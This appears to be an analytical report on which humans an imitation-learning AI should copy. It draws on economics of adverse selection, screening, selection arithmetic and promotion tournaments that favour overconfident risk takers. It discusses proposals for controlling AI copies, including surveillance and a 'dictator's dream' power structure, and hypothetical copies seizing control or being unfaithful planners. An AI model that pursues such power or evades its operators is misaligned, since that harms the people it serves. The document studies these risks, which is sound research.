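# Choosing which humans an AI should imitate: adverse selection and screening

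## Imitating people as a route to safe AI, and why it matters who is copied

Imitation learning trains an AI system to reproduce what a person does in each situation, without giving it a goal to maximise. Some AI safety researchers favour it because people are fairly well understood, and an AI that accurately imitates a person should be about as dangerous as that person. Its safety therefore depends on which person it copies. Developers would presumably want to copy capable people, who usually come to notice by winning something, such as a promotion, a market or an election. Such contests may reward skill, but also ambition, overconfidence (overrating one's own ability or the precision of one's judgement) and a taste for control (valuing the power to decide for its own sake). Economists and personnel psychologists have studied this kind of problem for decades, mostly in insurance, hiring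 and promotion.

### How a system learns to imitate

Imitation learning starts with a record of situations and what somebody did in them. A situation might be an email from a customer, and the action the reply that an employee typed. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, describe the usual training procedure for a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. The network receives a recorded situation and outputs a probability for each action the person might have taken. The training algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly so that the action the person took gets a higher probability. After enough repetitions, the network predicts the person's actions well. The system imitates the person once the developers let it carry out actions drawn from those probabilities.

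A different approach uses the same record to infer what the person wants, then builds a system to pursue it. Suppose the record shows a sales manager who works hard to raise revenue but once turned down a large client because the client asked for a bribe. A good imitator would turn the client down too. A system that infers "she wants revenue" and maximises revenue may well pay the bribe, since nothing in that goal rules it out, and may find ways of raising revenue that she would never have thought of. Cohen and Hutter make a similar distinction. They fear long-term planners, which developers train to be as competent as possible, far more than systems trained to be as human-like as possible.

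Today's chatbots fall between the two. According to *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025), all the leading language models are reinforcement learners (systems trained to earn a high score) with a penalty for diverging too far from a base model that only predicts. The discussion below therefore concerns a proposal for building AI, and applies to existing products only as far as they imitate.

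### Cohen's proposal

In *Just Imitate Humans?* (2019), a post on the forum LessWrong, the AI researcher Michael Cohen asked whether imitation alone might be enough to keep the world safe from dangerous AI. He suggested putting a group of people in a house with a computer, showing them images, videos and audio files, and recording what they type. A learning algorithm would then find the most probable model of the household's policy, the rule that gives the chance of each action in each situation, and the developers would freeze that model and run it. The copies could work much faster than a human thinks, and there could be very many of them. Cohen hoped that enough copies could prevent anyone from building an unfriendly AI. He was sure that seven billion would be enough, because each could watch one living person, and he thought further discussion might persuade him that a thousand would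 be.

These copies would have real power, since the tasks Cohen listed for them included monitoring individuals, hacking, making money and managing other copies. But the post's only remark about the people in the house is that they can be "happy humans who earnestly try to follow instructions". In the comments, Cohen sketched a version with many households, each with its own label. An operator who puts household 2's label in front of a question gets the answer household 2 would have given. Cohen noted that this lets operators choose who is imitated, but he offered no method for choosing.

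Wei Dai, another writer on AI safety, asked Cohen whether some of the imitated managers might develop ambitions to take over the world and shape it to their own ideals. Cohen replied that if the humans being imitated were well-adjusted, he did not expect everyone to end up dead, however strange things got for the copies. He said the question to ask was what the real humans would do if called in to choose the action. That seems the right test, but it depends heavily on the humans being well-adjusted, and somebody has to find such people and distinguish them from those who only seem well-adjusted.

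A commenter called shminux objected that humans are reasonably benign while they hold little power compared with others, and that groups who gain power often turn against everyone else. If so, the record from the house may not reveal the trait that matters most, because nobody there ever had the chance to show it. Cohen answered such worries by saying that the operators could keep the copies in check because they would control all the rewards, information and surveillance, an arrangement he called "a dictator's dream". Wei Dai replied that maintaining such a power structure might corrupt the real humans at the top of it, which means the operators' character would matter as well.

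### As safe as the person copied

The proposal depends on the claim that a faithful imitation is as safe as the human it imitates. An imitation is faithful if it acts as the person would, including in situations absent from the training data. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) proved a version of this claim in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* for an idealised learner that can keep asking the person for help.

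Their learner keeps a set of plausible models of the person and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them assigns it. Suppose three models put the chance that a manager approves an invoice at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and the chance that she refuses it at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. The learner approves with probability 0.6, refuses with probability 0.1, and hands the decision back to her with the remaining probability of 0.3. As long as the set contains the true model of the manager, the learner never takes an action on its own with a higher probability than she would. As evidence comes in, the models converge and the learner asks for help less often. In a toy simulation of a travel agency whose fussy clients quit if the restaurant recommendations stop suiting them, the learner needed an average of about 487 answers from the human over 32,768 timesteps, and no client quit in any of 20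 runs.

The theorem that matters for safety shows that a bad event that would have been extremely unlikely with the person in charge throughout stays unlikely with the imitator in charge. The guarantee is loose, because its upper limit on the event's probability under the imitator falls much more slowly than the probability under the person. It also rests on assumptions that Cohen and colleagues admit are often unrealistic, chiefly that the true description of the person is among the models the learner started with. More important for the choice of person, the guarantee covers only things that person would rarely do, so it gives no assurance about falsified accounts if the person would falsify them one year in five.

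There is also an informal argument for safety, based on how humans in general behave. Cohen and Hutter observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few humans who did so would accept human extinction. An AI that seized control and then let humanity die out would on both counts be a terrible imitation of any human, and easy to tell from one. An advanced imitation learner will probably imitate humans well, so it will probably not do this.

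This is a fairly persuasive argument about extinction, although its first half is weaker than its second. No human has ever had the means to take control of everybody, so history is a poor guide to how many would do it if they could. The second half does not depend on means, but "very few" describes a proportion of the whole population, and that proportion may be different among the people a developer picks.

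The argument offers much less reassurance about lesser harms. Humans embezzle, bully their subordinates, rig elections and gamble with other people's savings. An AI that did any of these things would still be an excellent imitation of some human, so it would pass a test of whether it is indistinguishable from humans. Catching these harms would require a narrower test of whether the AI is indistinguishable from a particular person who would not do such things. Cohen and Hutter aim to rebut claims about extinction and don't claim to address lesser harms. But for anyone who means to run a company or a ministry on imitated people, those harms are most of the problem, especially if thousands of copies share one person's fault.

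The imitation may also be unfaithful. David Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, suggested that a system might pick up human planning but miss its limits, for instance by planning over an unbounded future when the person looked only a little way ahead. Cohen and Hutter reply that a learner clever enough to be dangerous would also be clever enough to tell human planning from unlimited planning, and the dispute is not settled. From here on, this report assumes that the imitation is faithful, in which case safety depends entirely on the character of the person copied.

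### Templates and demonstrators

People can supply training data in two roles. A template is a person whose conduct as a whole developers train an AI to reproduce. A demonstrator is a person who supplies examples of how to do particular tasks. The residents of Cohen's house are templates, since the copy is supposed to do whatever they would do. A radiologist who marks tumours on a thousand scans is a demonstrator. Whether she cheats on her taxes has no obvious bearing on how the system reads scans, though how many of a person's other traits a model picks up from narrow data is a separate question. Research papers often use "demonstrator" for both roles, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda use it for a person who is a template in this sense.

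Developers only need to check a demonstrator's work, but when they use a person as a template, they take on everything she would do, including in positions she has never held. They have to judge that in advance from what they can see of her, which is mostly her competence. One commenter on Cohen's post thought the best plan was to imitate AI safety researchers and let the imitations solve the remaining safety problems. That idea is sensible, but it chooses the template by skill alone.

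### Lemons

Economists have a standard model of what can go wrong when one side of a deal knows something the other side doesn't. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, illustrated it with used cars. The owner of a car knows whether it is good or a "lemon", American slang for a bad car. The buyer can't tell, so good cars and lemons sell at the same price. Owners of good cars would rather keep them than sell at that price, so the cars on offer are disproportionately lemons.

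In his worked example, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car ought to change hands. But at a price of 1, only owners of cars worth 1 or less will sell. The average quality on offer is then 0.5, which is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody pays 1. If the price falls to 0.75, the top quarter of the remaining sellers leave, and the average quality falls to 0.375, worth about 0.56 to a buyer. At every price, the average car on offer is worth less to a buyer than the price, so no car is sold. The market fails because owners know more than buyers. If owners knew as little as buyers, the cars would sell at a price between 1 and 1.5.

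Akerlof found the same pattern in medical insurance for people over 65. When an insurer raises its price to cover the risk, the customers who stay are those most certain that they will need treatment, so the average customer is less healthy. Insurers call this adverse selection. The term can also describe choosing people, when the chosen group is worse on a hidden trait because of how people are chosen or come forward.

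Choosing templates, the people an AI will imitate, can go wrong in two ways. The first is the adverse selection Akerlof described. An offer to have one's judgement copied into thousands of positions of influence might appeal most to people who want influence, and they know this about themselves while the developers do not. The second doesn't require private knowledge. If the contests that reveal skill also favour overconfident people, then choosing the winners also selects for overconfidence, even though the winners generally don't know they are overconfident.

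### Screens

The usual remedy is screening, which means using tests, interviews or records to infer a hidden trait before choosing someone, as employers constantly do. *Signaling, Screening, and Information* (Spence, 1981) describes the starting point of the economic models: differences in ability are not evident to an employer at the time of hiring "or even soon thereafter", so employers use imperfect indicators to decide whom to hire.

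Suppose a bank wants to hire someone to run a trading desk. It can see every applicant's record of profits, but it can't see that one of them made his by taking risks that haven't gone wrong yet. The bank might call former employers, give applicants an honesty questionnaire and interview them at length. If the scores from these checks are at all correlated with how people later behave, the bank can reduce its chance of hiring him. Otherwise, the money spent on screening is wasted.

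Economists also use "screening" to mean offering people a choice that leads them to sort themselves. When it announced the Nobel prize that Akerlof shared with Michael Spence and Joseph Stiglitz, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) gave the example of an insurer that offers a menu of contracts, some with a much lower premium and a higher deductible (the part of a loss that the customer pays). Customers who expect few accidents choose the low premium, which separates them from riskier customers. The bank could try something similar by holding back half the trader's bonus for five years, which ought to deter a trader who expects his positions to collapse in two.

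Copying capable people raises two questions. Does choosing people for competence also bring in unwanted traits, and can screening remove those traits? Akerlof's used-car market leaves the first question open. That market fails because the owners of good cars stay away, but honest or cautious people may not stay away from success in the same way. Skill and decency might be unrelated, or might even go together, in which case picking the most capable people would not mean picking people of worse character.

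## How selecting for one trait shifts others

If a developer picks people for one trait, the average of every correlated trait also shifts. The size of the shift depends on how strong the correlation is and how selective the developer is. The calculation is short for traits that follow a bell curve.

### The correlated response

Call the trait that the developer selects for X and the hidden trait Y. Measure both in standard deviations from the population average, so that someone at 0 is average and only about 2.3% of people are above +2. If the two traits are jointly normal (each follows a bell curve, and so does any weighted sum of them), then for every person

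Y = rX + e

where r is the correlation between the traits and e is a remainder unrelated to X. Choosing people with a high X has no effect on e, which still averages zero among the people chosen. Their average Y is therefore r times their average X. Geneticists call this shift the correlated response to selection.

When people are chosen for scoring above a cutoff on trait X, their average X is the height of the bell curve at the cutoff divided by the share of people above it. For the top 1%, the cutoff is 2.33 standard deviations above the population mean, the height there is 0.0267, and the average is 2.67 standard deviations above the mean. If X is competence and its correlation with taste for control is a weak 0.2, the most competent 1% average 0.2 × 2.67 = 0.53 standard deviations above the population mean in taste for control.

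This shift matters much more at the extremes. Taste for control still varies almost as much within the chosen group as outside it (its standard deviation is 0.98), so a person at +2 is only about 1.5 standard deviations above the group's average. The share of people above +2 rises from 2.3% to about 7%, and the share above +3 rises more than fourfold, from 0.13% to about 0.6%. If the correlation were negative, at −0.2, the share above +2 would fall to about 0.5%, and picking the most competent people would itself be a fairly good safety measure.

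Breeders use the same arithmetic. *Genetic Parameters of Methane Emission, Feed Efficiency, Feeding Behaviour, and Growth Traits* uses a formula of this kind to estimate how selecting beef cattle on methane emissions would change their appetite and growth. *Cost and accuracy of advanced breeding trial designs in apple* gives the average X as 1.76 when breeders keep the top 10% and 2.06 when they keep the top 5%. With a correlation of 0.2, going from the top 10% to the top 1% raises the shift in Y from 0.35 to 0.53. Selecting one person in a million would raise it to about 1.

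Breeders lose part of the selected parents' advantage in the next generation. *Quantitative Genetic Modeling of the Parental Care Hypothesis* sets out the standard formula, the breeder's equation, which multiplies that advantage by heritability, a fraction usually well below one. A faithful imitation keeps the whole shift, including any unwanted changes.

### Choosing on skill and choosing on achievement

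A developer can rarely observe skill directly and usually sees achievement, which also depends on drive, or how much someone wants to succeed. Suppose skill and drive are normally distributed, uncorrelated and equally variable, and achievement is their sum. If the developer could pick the top 1% of people by skill, their skill would average 2.67 standard deviations above the population mean, and their average drive would be the same as the population's.

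Picking the top 1% on achievement, the sum of skill and drive, raises both traits. Each has a correlation of 0.71 (one divided by the square root of two) with the sum, so each averages 0.71 × 2.67, or about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean. The developer gets less skill than by choosing on skill alone, but also gets a lot of drive. More than 40% of the group are more than two standard deviations above the mean on drive, compared with 2.3% of the population, while only about 27% are in the top 1% for skill. *Why the tails come apart* (Lewis, 2015) uses scatterplots to show that even when two traits are fairly strongly correlated, the points furthest along one axis are rarely the furthest along the other.

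Among the top 1% by achievement, skill and drive have a correlation of about −0.8, although they were unrelated in the population. This is Berkson's effect, in which two traits that each help people into a group tend to become negatively correlated within it. The figure follows from a formula by the statistician Tallis, which *Instrumental Variables with Treatment-Induced Selection* (2020) restates. Keeping only the top 1% removes 90% of the variance in achievement. The covariance between skill and drive falls from 0 to −0.71 × 0.71 × 0.90 = −0.45, and the variance of each falls from 1 to 0.55. Dividing −0.45 by 0.55 gives −0.82.

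People in the group all have nearly the same total of skill plus drive. The standard deviation of that total drops from 1.41 to 0.44, while the difference between skill and drive varies as much as before. So the members differ mainly in how much of their total comes from skill and how much from drive.

The table gives the corresponding results for other ways of calculating achievement. Each row describes the top 1%, and "luck" stands for anything unrelated to skill and drive that varies as much as they do.

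| Basis of selection | Average skill | Average drive | Correlation of skill and drive within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill alone | 2.67 | 0 | 0 |
| Skill + drive | 1.88 | 1.88 | −0.82 |
| Skill + half of drive | 2.38 | 1.19 | −0.76 |
| Skill + drive + luck | 1.54 | 1.54 | −0.43 |
| Skill + drive, correlated at 0.2 in the population | 2.06 | 2.06 | −0.75 |

Drive rises substantially in every version that includes it. Luck weakens Berkson's effect, because a lucky person can reach the top without an unusual amount of either trait. But luck also means the developer gets less skill for the same selectivity.

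Among equally successful people, then, the more skilled had less drive. If two founders have built equally large companies and one does much better on tests of skill, a developer who wants skill without drive should copy her. But she probably still has more drive than most people. At the group's average level of achievement, skill and drive add up to 3.77, so her drive would be average only if her skill were 3.77, a level that roughly one person in 12,000 reaches.

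A moderately good test of skill might serve the developer better than a record of success. If test scores correlate with skill at 0.71 and their errors are unrelated to drive, the top 1% on the test are as skilled as the top 1% on achievement, but no more driven than average. Real tests won't separate skill from drive so cleanly, because driven people presumably prepare harder.

It is reasonable to start by assuming that intelligence and drive are uncorrelated, at least when drive means persistence. *The grit effect* followed candidates for army special operations forces, 58% of whom completed the selection course. It reports a correlation of −0.07 between intelligence and grit (persistence towards long-term goals), yet both predicted who would finish. A candidate one standard deviation higher in grit had 32% higher odds of completing the course, after allowing for intelligence, fitness,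 age and schooling. None of the candidates scored below 100 for intelligence, which might have distorted the correlation, but *Grit (effortful persistence) can be measured with a short scale* cites a meta-analysis that also found almost no correlation (0.05). However, persistence is different from wanting to control other people, and these correlations may not hold for real executives.

### A dispute about elite performers

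Berkson's effect can mislead anyone who studies only successful people. In *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (2025), Güllich, Barth and colleagues reviewed data on 34,839 top adult performers, including Nobel laureates, Olympic champions and leading chess players, and found that at the highest adult levels, the better performers had tended to be worse when young. Michel Nivard replied that early and adult performance are positively related in the population and that the negative slope among the elite is "the mechanical consequence of selection" (quoted in *Selektions bias*, a 2025 Danish blog post by Punditokraterne). A preprint, *Studying the Best Can Mislead*, similarly criticizes expertise researchers for selecting elite samples by the same success they want to explain.

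Nivard's objection is plausible, but it needs one more assumption. Under joint normality, a cutoff on adult performance alone would weaken the positive correlation without reversing it. The correlation would reverse only if early performance also directly helped people into the elite, perhaps because academies give places to the best juniors. Güllich and colleagues say that many elite programmes try to select top young performers, so this could well be happening.

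A developer choosing whom to copy could make the same mistake. If a survey of top executives found that the most skilled among them were the least driven, the developer might conclude that recruiting from the top avoids drive. In the skill-plus-drive model, the survey would be accurate, but the executives would still average 1.9 standard deviations above normal in drive.

### Range restriction

Selection also narrows the differences among the people who remain, which makes them harder for later screens to tell apart. This is called range restriction. *Range Restriction Adjustments in the Prediction of Military Job Performance* (Dunbar and Linn, 1991) illustrates it with 5,000 simulated people whose test scores had a correlation of 0.60 with job performance. Among the top half of scorers, the correlation was only about 0.40. The test was as accurate as before, but the scores varied less, so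 chance accounted for a larger share of the differences in performance.

Selecting people with a test can make that test look worse than a less predictive one. In another of Dunbar and Linn's examples, the correlation with performance among applicants is 0.50 for test Z and 0.45 for test X. If an employer hires the top 5% on Z, the correlation among those hired is 0.21 for Z and 0.30 for X. The employer might well drop Z, although it is the better test for applicants in general and looks worse only because the employer has already used it.

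Selecting for achievement also weakens a screen for drive. Suppose a questionnaire correlates 0.50 with drive in the general population and measures nothing related to skill. Among the top 1% on achievement, the standard deviation of drive is 0.74 instead of 1, and the questionnaire's correlation with drive falls to 0.39. A developer who chooses successful people therefore gets a group with more drive on average, but the questionnaire is worse at identifying the least driven members.

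The right correlation to use depends on the decision. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* cites the psychologist Cyril Burt's complaint about the "time-honoured fallacy" of judging a selection exam by how well it ranks the people who passed. Burt was right about exams meant to sort all the applicants. But a developer who will choose only among famous founders needs the lower correlation found within that group, because the screen has to distinguish between its members.

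Researchers often want the correlation for everyone but have data only on the people an employer kept. The usual remedy is the Pearson-Lawley formulas, which estimate the original correlation from how much selection has shrunk the spread. They assume that the traits are linearly related and that the scatter around the line is the same everywhere. In the simulation where selection on the test had cut the correlation from 0.60 to about 0.40, the correction brings it back to 0.58. The formulas are less accurate when the researcher doesn't know what the selection was based on. Dunbar and Linn simulated selection on a third variable, then corrected as if it had been on the test. The corrected correlation was 0.54, still below the true 0.60.

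That error is likely with successful people, who passed a series of unrecorded filters. Some of the filtering is self-selection, since people decide whether to apply before any selector sees them, as *Construct-level predictive validity of educational attainment and intellectual aptitude tests* points out about medical students. Corrected figures are also imprecise. In one of Dunbar and Linn's examples, the population varies three times as much as the selected group, which is about the ratio when an employer keeps only the top 1%. A researcher then needs about 430 people to match the precision that 100 would give without the correction.

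### When the arithmetic fails

All of these figures rest on assumptions that may not hold for exceptional people. One is that the relationship between competence and taste for control stays linear at the extremes. Suppose taste for control rises with competence only up to 1.5 standard deviations above average and then levels off. The correlation in the population would barely change, from 0.20 to about 0.19, but the top 1% in competence would average only 0.3 standard deviations above normal in taste for control instead of 0.53. If the link instead appeared only near the top, the top 1% would have more taste for control than the population correlation predicts, and a survey of ordinary people could miss the link completely.

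The range-restriction formulas have the same weakness. Dunbar and Linn describe simulations in which a researcher keeps the top 10% and knows exactly how they were chosen. The corrected correlation was still about 0.12 too low when the regression line flattened at the extremes, and about 0.04 too high when the scatter around the line narrowed there (on Fisher's scale, which is close to the ordinary one for modest correlations). *An Investigation of the Accuracy of the Pearson Selection Formulas* (1969) judged such corrections unsatisfactory even for moderate selection.

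The bell curve also matters, because under it extreme results tend to come from both skill and drive. If one ingredient has a heavy tail, meaning that enormous values are rare but not vanishingly so, it can produce extreme results by itself. Suppose achievement is skill plus windfall, and one person in a thousand gets a windfall worth 10 standard deviations of skill. Almost everyone whose achievement is above 5 standard deviations got the windfall, and their average skill is ordinary.

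*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this for AI training, where the score has two independent parts, usefulness and error. If the error has a heavy tail and usefulness a sufficiently lighter one, then as the cutoff rises, the average usefulness of the items that pass falls back to what it was before any selection. If the error's tail is light enough and usefulness has no upper limit, average usefulness rises without limit. Similarly, choosing the most extreme achievers could bring in people with extreme drive and ordinary skill, or the reverse, depending on which trait has the heavier tail. The theorems describe what happens as the cutoff rises indefinitely, so they may be little guide to the effect of a top-1% cutoff.

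The bell-curve figures can apply even to wealth and company size, which have heavy tails. If skill and drive multiply each other's effects, normally distributed traits can produce heavy-tailed fortunes. For instance, if wealth grows exponentially with skill plus drive, the richest 1% are exactly the top 1% on the sum, so all the earlier figures hold.

The arithmetic also assumes that a trait is the same in every situation. Plant breeders can't assume this, because a wheat line that does well on the trial plot may do badly on farms. *Target Population of Environments for Wheat Breeding in India* therefore scales the expected gain by the genetic correlation between performance in the two environments. People's traits could also differ between situations. If drive in an ordinary career has a correlation of only 0.5 with drive in a position of great power, and nothing else about success predicts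 drive in that position, then the 1.9 standard deviations shrink to about 0.9 once the copies hold power. The skill a developer hoped for may shrink in the same way. Measuring the actual correlation would require records of the same people in both situations, and very few people have ever held the kind of power that Cohen had in mind for the copies.

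## Why contests and track records favour overconfidence and risk taking

People's results depend on the risks they take as well as on their skill and drive. A manager who bets her whole budget on one product may do no better on average than a colleague who spreads his over five, but she is more likely to have the best result in the company, and also the worst. If the company promotes whoever has the best result, it will promote gamblers more often than their skill justifies. Some of them will be overconfident people who think their bets are safer than they are.

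### Promotion tournaments

A promotion tournament is a contest in which the best relative performer gets the higher post. The economists Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen (1981) worked out the standard theory in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*. In their simplest case, two equally able workers compete for one prize, and each worker's output is effort plus luck. Whoever produces more earns W₁ and the other earns W₂, however close the result. Each worker adds effort until a little more would cost him as much as it adds to his expected pay. Both end up at the level of effort e where

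C′(e) = (W₁ − W₂) × g(0)

Here C′(e) is the cost of one more unit of effort, W₁ − W₂ is the gap between the prizes, and g(0) measures how likely a near tie is, which matters because a little extra effort changes the result only when the two workers are close. Suppose each worker's luck follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Then g(0) is 0.28, so a tenth of a unit of extra effort raises the chance of winning by about 2.8 percentage points. That is worth £2,800 if the winner earns £100,000 more than the loser. If the standard deviation doubles, g(0) halves, and the firm has to double the gap to get the same effort.

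Pay may jump so sharply near the top of a company partly because a CEO's salary also motivates everyone who hopes to become CEO. Paying workers by rank, as in a tournament, also suits a firm that can rank its workers but can't measure exactly what each one produces.

In this simple version, workers choose only how hard to work. Managers usually also choose how much risk to take, and a single prize encourages them to take more, because second place and tenth place both win nothing. The temptation is strongest for people already behind. *Copy Trading* (Apesteguia, Oechssler and Weidenholzer, 2018) cites a finding by Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel that rankings made underperforming finance professionals take more risk.

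### How overconfident managers become CEOs

In *Overconfidence, CEO Selection, and Corporate Governance* (2008), Anand Goel and Anjan Thakor modelled a tournament among managers who want to become CEO. Overconfident managers in the model overestimate how precise their information is, so they underestimate the remaining risk.

In Goel and Thakor's model, each manager chooses how risky a project to take on. The board can't observe ability, so it infers it from results and promotes the manager with the highest result. Managers dislike risk, but an overconfident manager sees less of it in a project, so he picks a riskier one than a rational manager with the same tastes would. His results therefore vary more, which makes him more likely to have the highest result, although he is no more able than the others. They conclude that an overconfident manager has a better chance of becoming CEO than a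 rational one, even if the board tries to maximise the firm's value.

The board may not regret its choice, because a moderately overconfident CEO can be good for the firm. Shareholders can spread their money over many companies, so one failed project doesn't hurt them much. A CEO whose career depends on the project has more to lose, and will turn down some risky projects that shareholders would want. Overconfidence makes the CEO more willing to take them on.

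Suppose projects of a certain kind lose £4 million on average, and the CEO makes her own forecast for each one. Her forecasts are noisy, so she should move only 30% of the way from the average to her forecast. If she forecasts a profit of £14 million, the right estimate is a profit of £1.4 million (−4 + 0.3 × 18). Shareholders would want the project, but she rejects it because she insists on an expected profit of at least £2 million to make up for the risk to herself. A slightly overconfident CEO, who moves 40% of the way, estimates £3.2 million and goes ahead. If the forecast is only £5 million, the right estimate is a loss of £1.3 million, and both CEOs turn the project down. But an extremely overconfident CEO, who moves 80% of the way, estimates a profit of £3.2 million and goes ahead with a project that loses shareholders money on average.

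Overconfident CEOs in Goel and Thakor's model also spend too little on gathering information, presumably because they think they already know enough. The board dismisses CEOs who are extremely diffident or extremely overconfident.

A developer who copied the surviving CEOs would therefore probably get moderately overconfident copies. Moderate overconfidence helps a firm whose CEO would otherwise be too timid, but it does only harm in a job where the main danger is taking too much risk, such as deciding whether a reactor is safe to restart.

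### Ten managers

Taking more risk can give a contestant a large advantage. For example, ten managers with the same average results compete for one promotion. Nine have results with a standard deviation of 1, while the tenth takes more risk and has a standard deviation of 1.5. If all ten took the same risk, each would win 10% of the time. Instead, the risk taker wins about 18% of the time and each of the others about 9%.

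To see why, suppose the risk taker has a good year, one of his own standard deviations above average. His result is 1.5, which beats any one steady rival with probability 0.93 and all nine with probability 0.93⁹, or about 0.54. A steady manager who has an equally good year by her own standards gets a result of 1. That would beat nine steady rivals only about 21% of the time. Averaging over every kind of year gives the risk taker's overall chance:

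P = ∫ φ(z) Φ(1.5z)⁹ dz ≈ 0.18

where z is how good a year he has, φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z, and Φ(1.5z) is the chance that one steady rival does worse than he does.

He also comes last 18% of the time, but if there is only one prize, coming last is no worse than coming second. Even if he were a worse manager, with an average nearly 0.6 below everyone else's, he would still win one contest in ten.

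The risk taker's advantage grows with the number of rivals. With one rival, he wins half the time, the same as if he took no extra risk. With 99 rivals, he wins about 5.4% of the time instead of 1%. The formula for correlated traits does not capture this effect, because risk taking and output are uncorrelated in the example.

Repeated rounds make the effect much stronger. Suppose 10,000 managers compete, and a tenth of them are risk takers. All are equally good, so the competition can select only for risk taking. They compete in random groups of ten, and the winner of each group goes on to the next round, where everyone's luck is drawn afresh. Risk takers make up 17% of the 1,000 winners of the first round, 27% of the 100 winners of the second and 41% of the ten winners of the third. The winner of the fourth and final round has a 58% chance of being a risk taker.

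Promoting only the best performer favours risk takers, but firing only the worst has the opposite effect. If a firm fires the worst performer in each group of ten, the risk taker survives a round 82% of the time, compared with 91% for each steady manager. A developer who wanted cautious people for an AI to imitate could therefore do better by choosing at random among those who had never done very badly than by choosing the person who had done best.

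### Evidence from managers

This argument requires that managers are still overconfident when they come up for promotion. *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory* (Huffman, Raymond and Shvets, 2022) found that overconfidence can persist despite years of feedback. It studied a chain of food and drink stores whose managers compete for bonuses every quarter and see the full rankings each time. In late 2015, the researchers asked 239 managers which fifth of the next ranking they would finish in, and offered about $22 for a correct answer. A third of those who answered predicted the top fifth, and only about a tenth predicted the bottom fifth. Of the predictions, 47% were too high and 17% were too low.

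Those errors don't prove that the managers were overconfident, because some had bad luck and some may have had good private reasons for optimism. So the researchers compared the managers' predictions with those of a statistical model based on each manager's past results. Of the 77 managers compared, 48% were overconfident and 21% were underconfident. Experience didn't seem to help. About 36% of managers with less than two years in the job predicted their fifth correctly, compared with about 35% of longer-serving managers.

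Memory may explain why the managers failed to learn. Huffman and colleagues also asked them to recall their rank in an earlier tournament, about two months after its results came out. The best performers remembered accurately, but those lower down made large errors, mostly in their own favour. Managers with flattering memories were especially likely to make overconfident predictions. The researchers think people may be motivated to remember themselves as better than they were, but they don't rule out other causes.

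The overconfident managers did no better or worse overall. They tended to have higher profits but lower customer service scores, so a firm that promoted on profits alone might well favour them. They also hired fewer assistant managers than the firm's guidelines recommended. In an experiment where a worker had to solve one of two equally difficult puzzles, the overconfident managers were more willing to pay to choose the puzzle themselves instead of letting the worker choose. This looks like a taste for control, but they may have thought they would choose better.

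The study is good evidence that overconfidence can survive feedback, but it doesn't test whether overconfidence leads to promotion, because the managers competed for bonuses and stayed in the same kind of job. They also overrated how they would rank against others, whereas Goel and Thakor's managers overrate the precision of their information, and a person can do one without the other.

In *The Emergence of Male Leadership in Competitive Environments* (2012), Ernesto Reuben and colleagues had groups of business students choose representatives to compete at an arithmetic task they had all done many months before. The groups chose women less often than the women's earlier scores warranted, which the researchers attributed mainly to men's inflated view of their own earlier performance. Choosing a representative is closer to a promotion decision, but candidates could talk themselves up, so overconfidence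 could help them in a different way than it does in Goel and Thakor's model.

*CEO Optimism and Forced Turnover* (Campbell, Gallmeyer and colleagues, 2011) found that boards were more likely to force out CEOs with low or high optimism than those with moderate optimism. This fits the prediction about dismissals, but it provides little evidence on whether overconfident managers were more likely to become CEO, which matters most for choosing templates.

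### Overconfidence and effort

Overconfident people may also win promotions by working harder. A worker who overestimates what an hour of her work achieves has a reason to put in more hours. *Positive Self-Image in Tournaments* (Luís Santos-Pinto, 2010) analyses workers who overestimate their productivity and finds that firms often earn higher profits from them, while the workers are worse off.

The promoted group may then be less able than it looks. Suppose ability follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and a firm promotes anyone whose output exceeds 1.28. Ordinary workers' output equals their ability, so a tenth of them are promoted, with an average ability of 1.75. Overconfident workers are equally able as a group, but their extra effort adds 0.5 to their output, so about 22% of them are promoted, with an average ability of 1.35. The firm may be happy with this, since the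 extra output is real. But a developer who took promotion as a sign of good judgement would pick too many overconfident people and overrate their ability.

Overconfidence can also reduce effort. In Lazear and Rosen's model, effort matters when the race is close. A worker who thinks he is two units ahead of his rival believes a near tie is unlikely, so he puts the term g at 0.10 instead of 0.28 and has much less reason to work hard. Overconfident people should therefore work harder if they overrate what their effort achieves, but may work less if they overrate their lead.

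### Copying the best performer

A developer who looks through many people's track records and copies the person with the best one gets the same bias as from a formal contest, because this is a contest among all of them.

*Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability* (Denrell and Liu, 2012) argues that the best performers may on average be less able than people who did slightly less well. This can happen when luck affects some people's results much more than others', perhaps because those people take bigger risks or because an early success leads to later ones.

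Suppose skill follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and a person's result is skill plus luck. Nine people in ten are steady, and their luck has a standard deviation of 0.5. The rest are gamblers, whose luck has a standard deviation of 3. The best estimate of a steady person's skill is 0.8 times their result, because skill accounts for 80% of the variance in that group's results. For a gambler, it is only 0.1 times the result. An observer who sees only the result has to weigh the chance that the person is steady against the chance that they are a gambler.

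| Result | Chance that the person is a gambler | Expected skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 14% | 1.41 |
| 2.5 | 26% | 1.55 |
| 3 | 48% | 1.40 |
| 4 | 91% | 0.64 |
| 5 | Over 99% | 0.51 |

Expected skill rises with the result at first, then falls, because steady people almost never get a result of 4 or 5. A developer who copied the person with a result of 5 would almost certainly be copying a gambler with slightly above-average skill. Someone with a result of 2.5 would be a much better choice. This reversal depends on luck affecting some people's results more than others'. If everyone's luck came from the same bell curve, the person with the best result would still be the best guess, however much luck mattered.

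Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, show that correctly predicting an extreme event, such as a huge hit, can be a sign of poor forecasting ability. Someone who overreacts to her own hunches will make more extreme predictions than a sensible forecaster. Most of these predictions will be wrong, but when something extreme does happen, she is more likely to have predicted it. This is the same overconfidence as in Goel and Thakor's model, and investors and journalists may mistake it for vision.

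### Experiments on imitation

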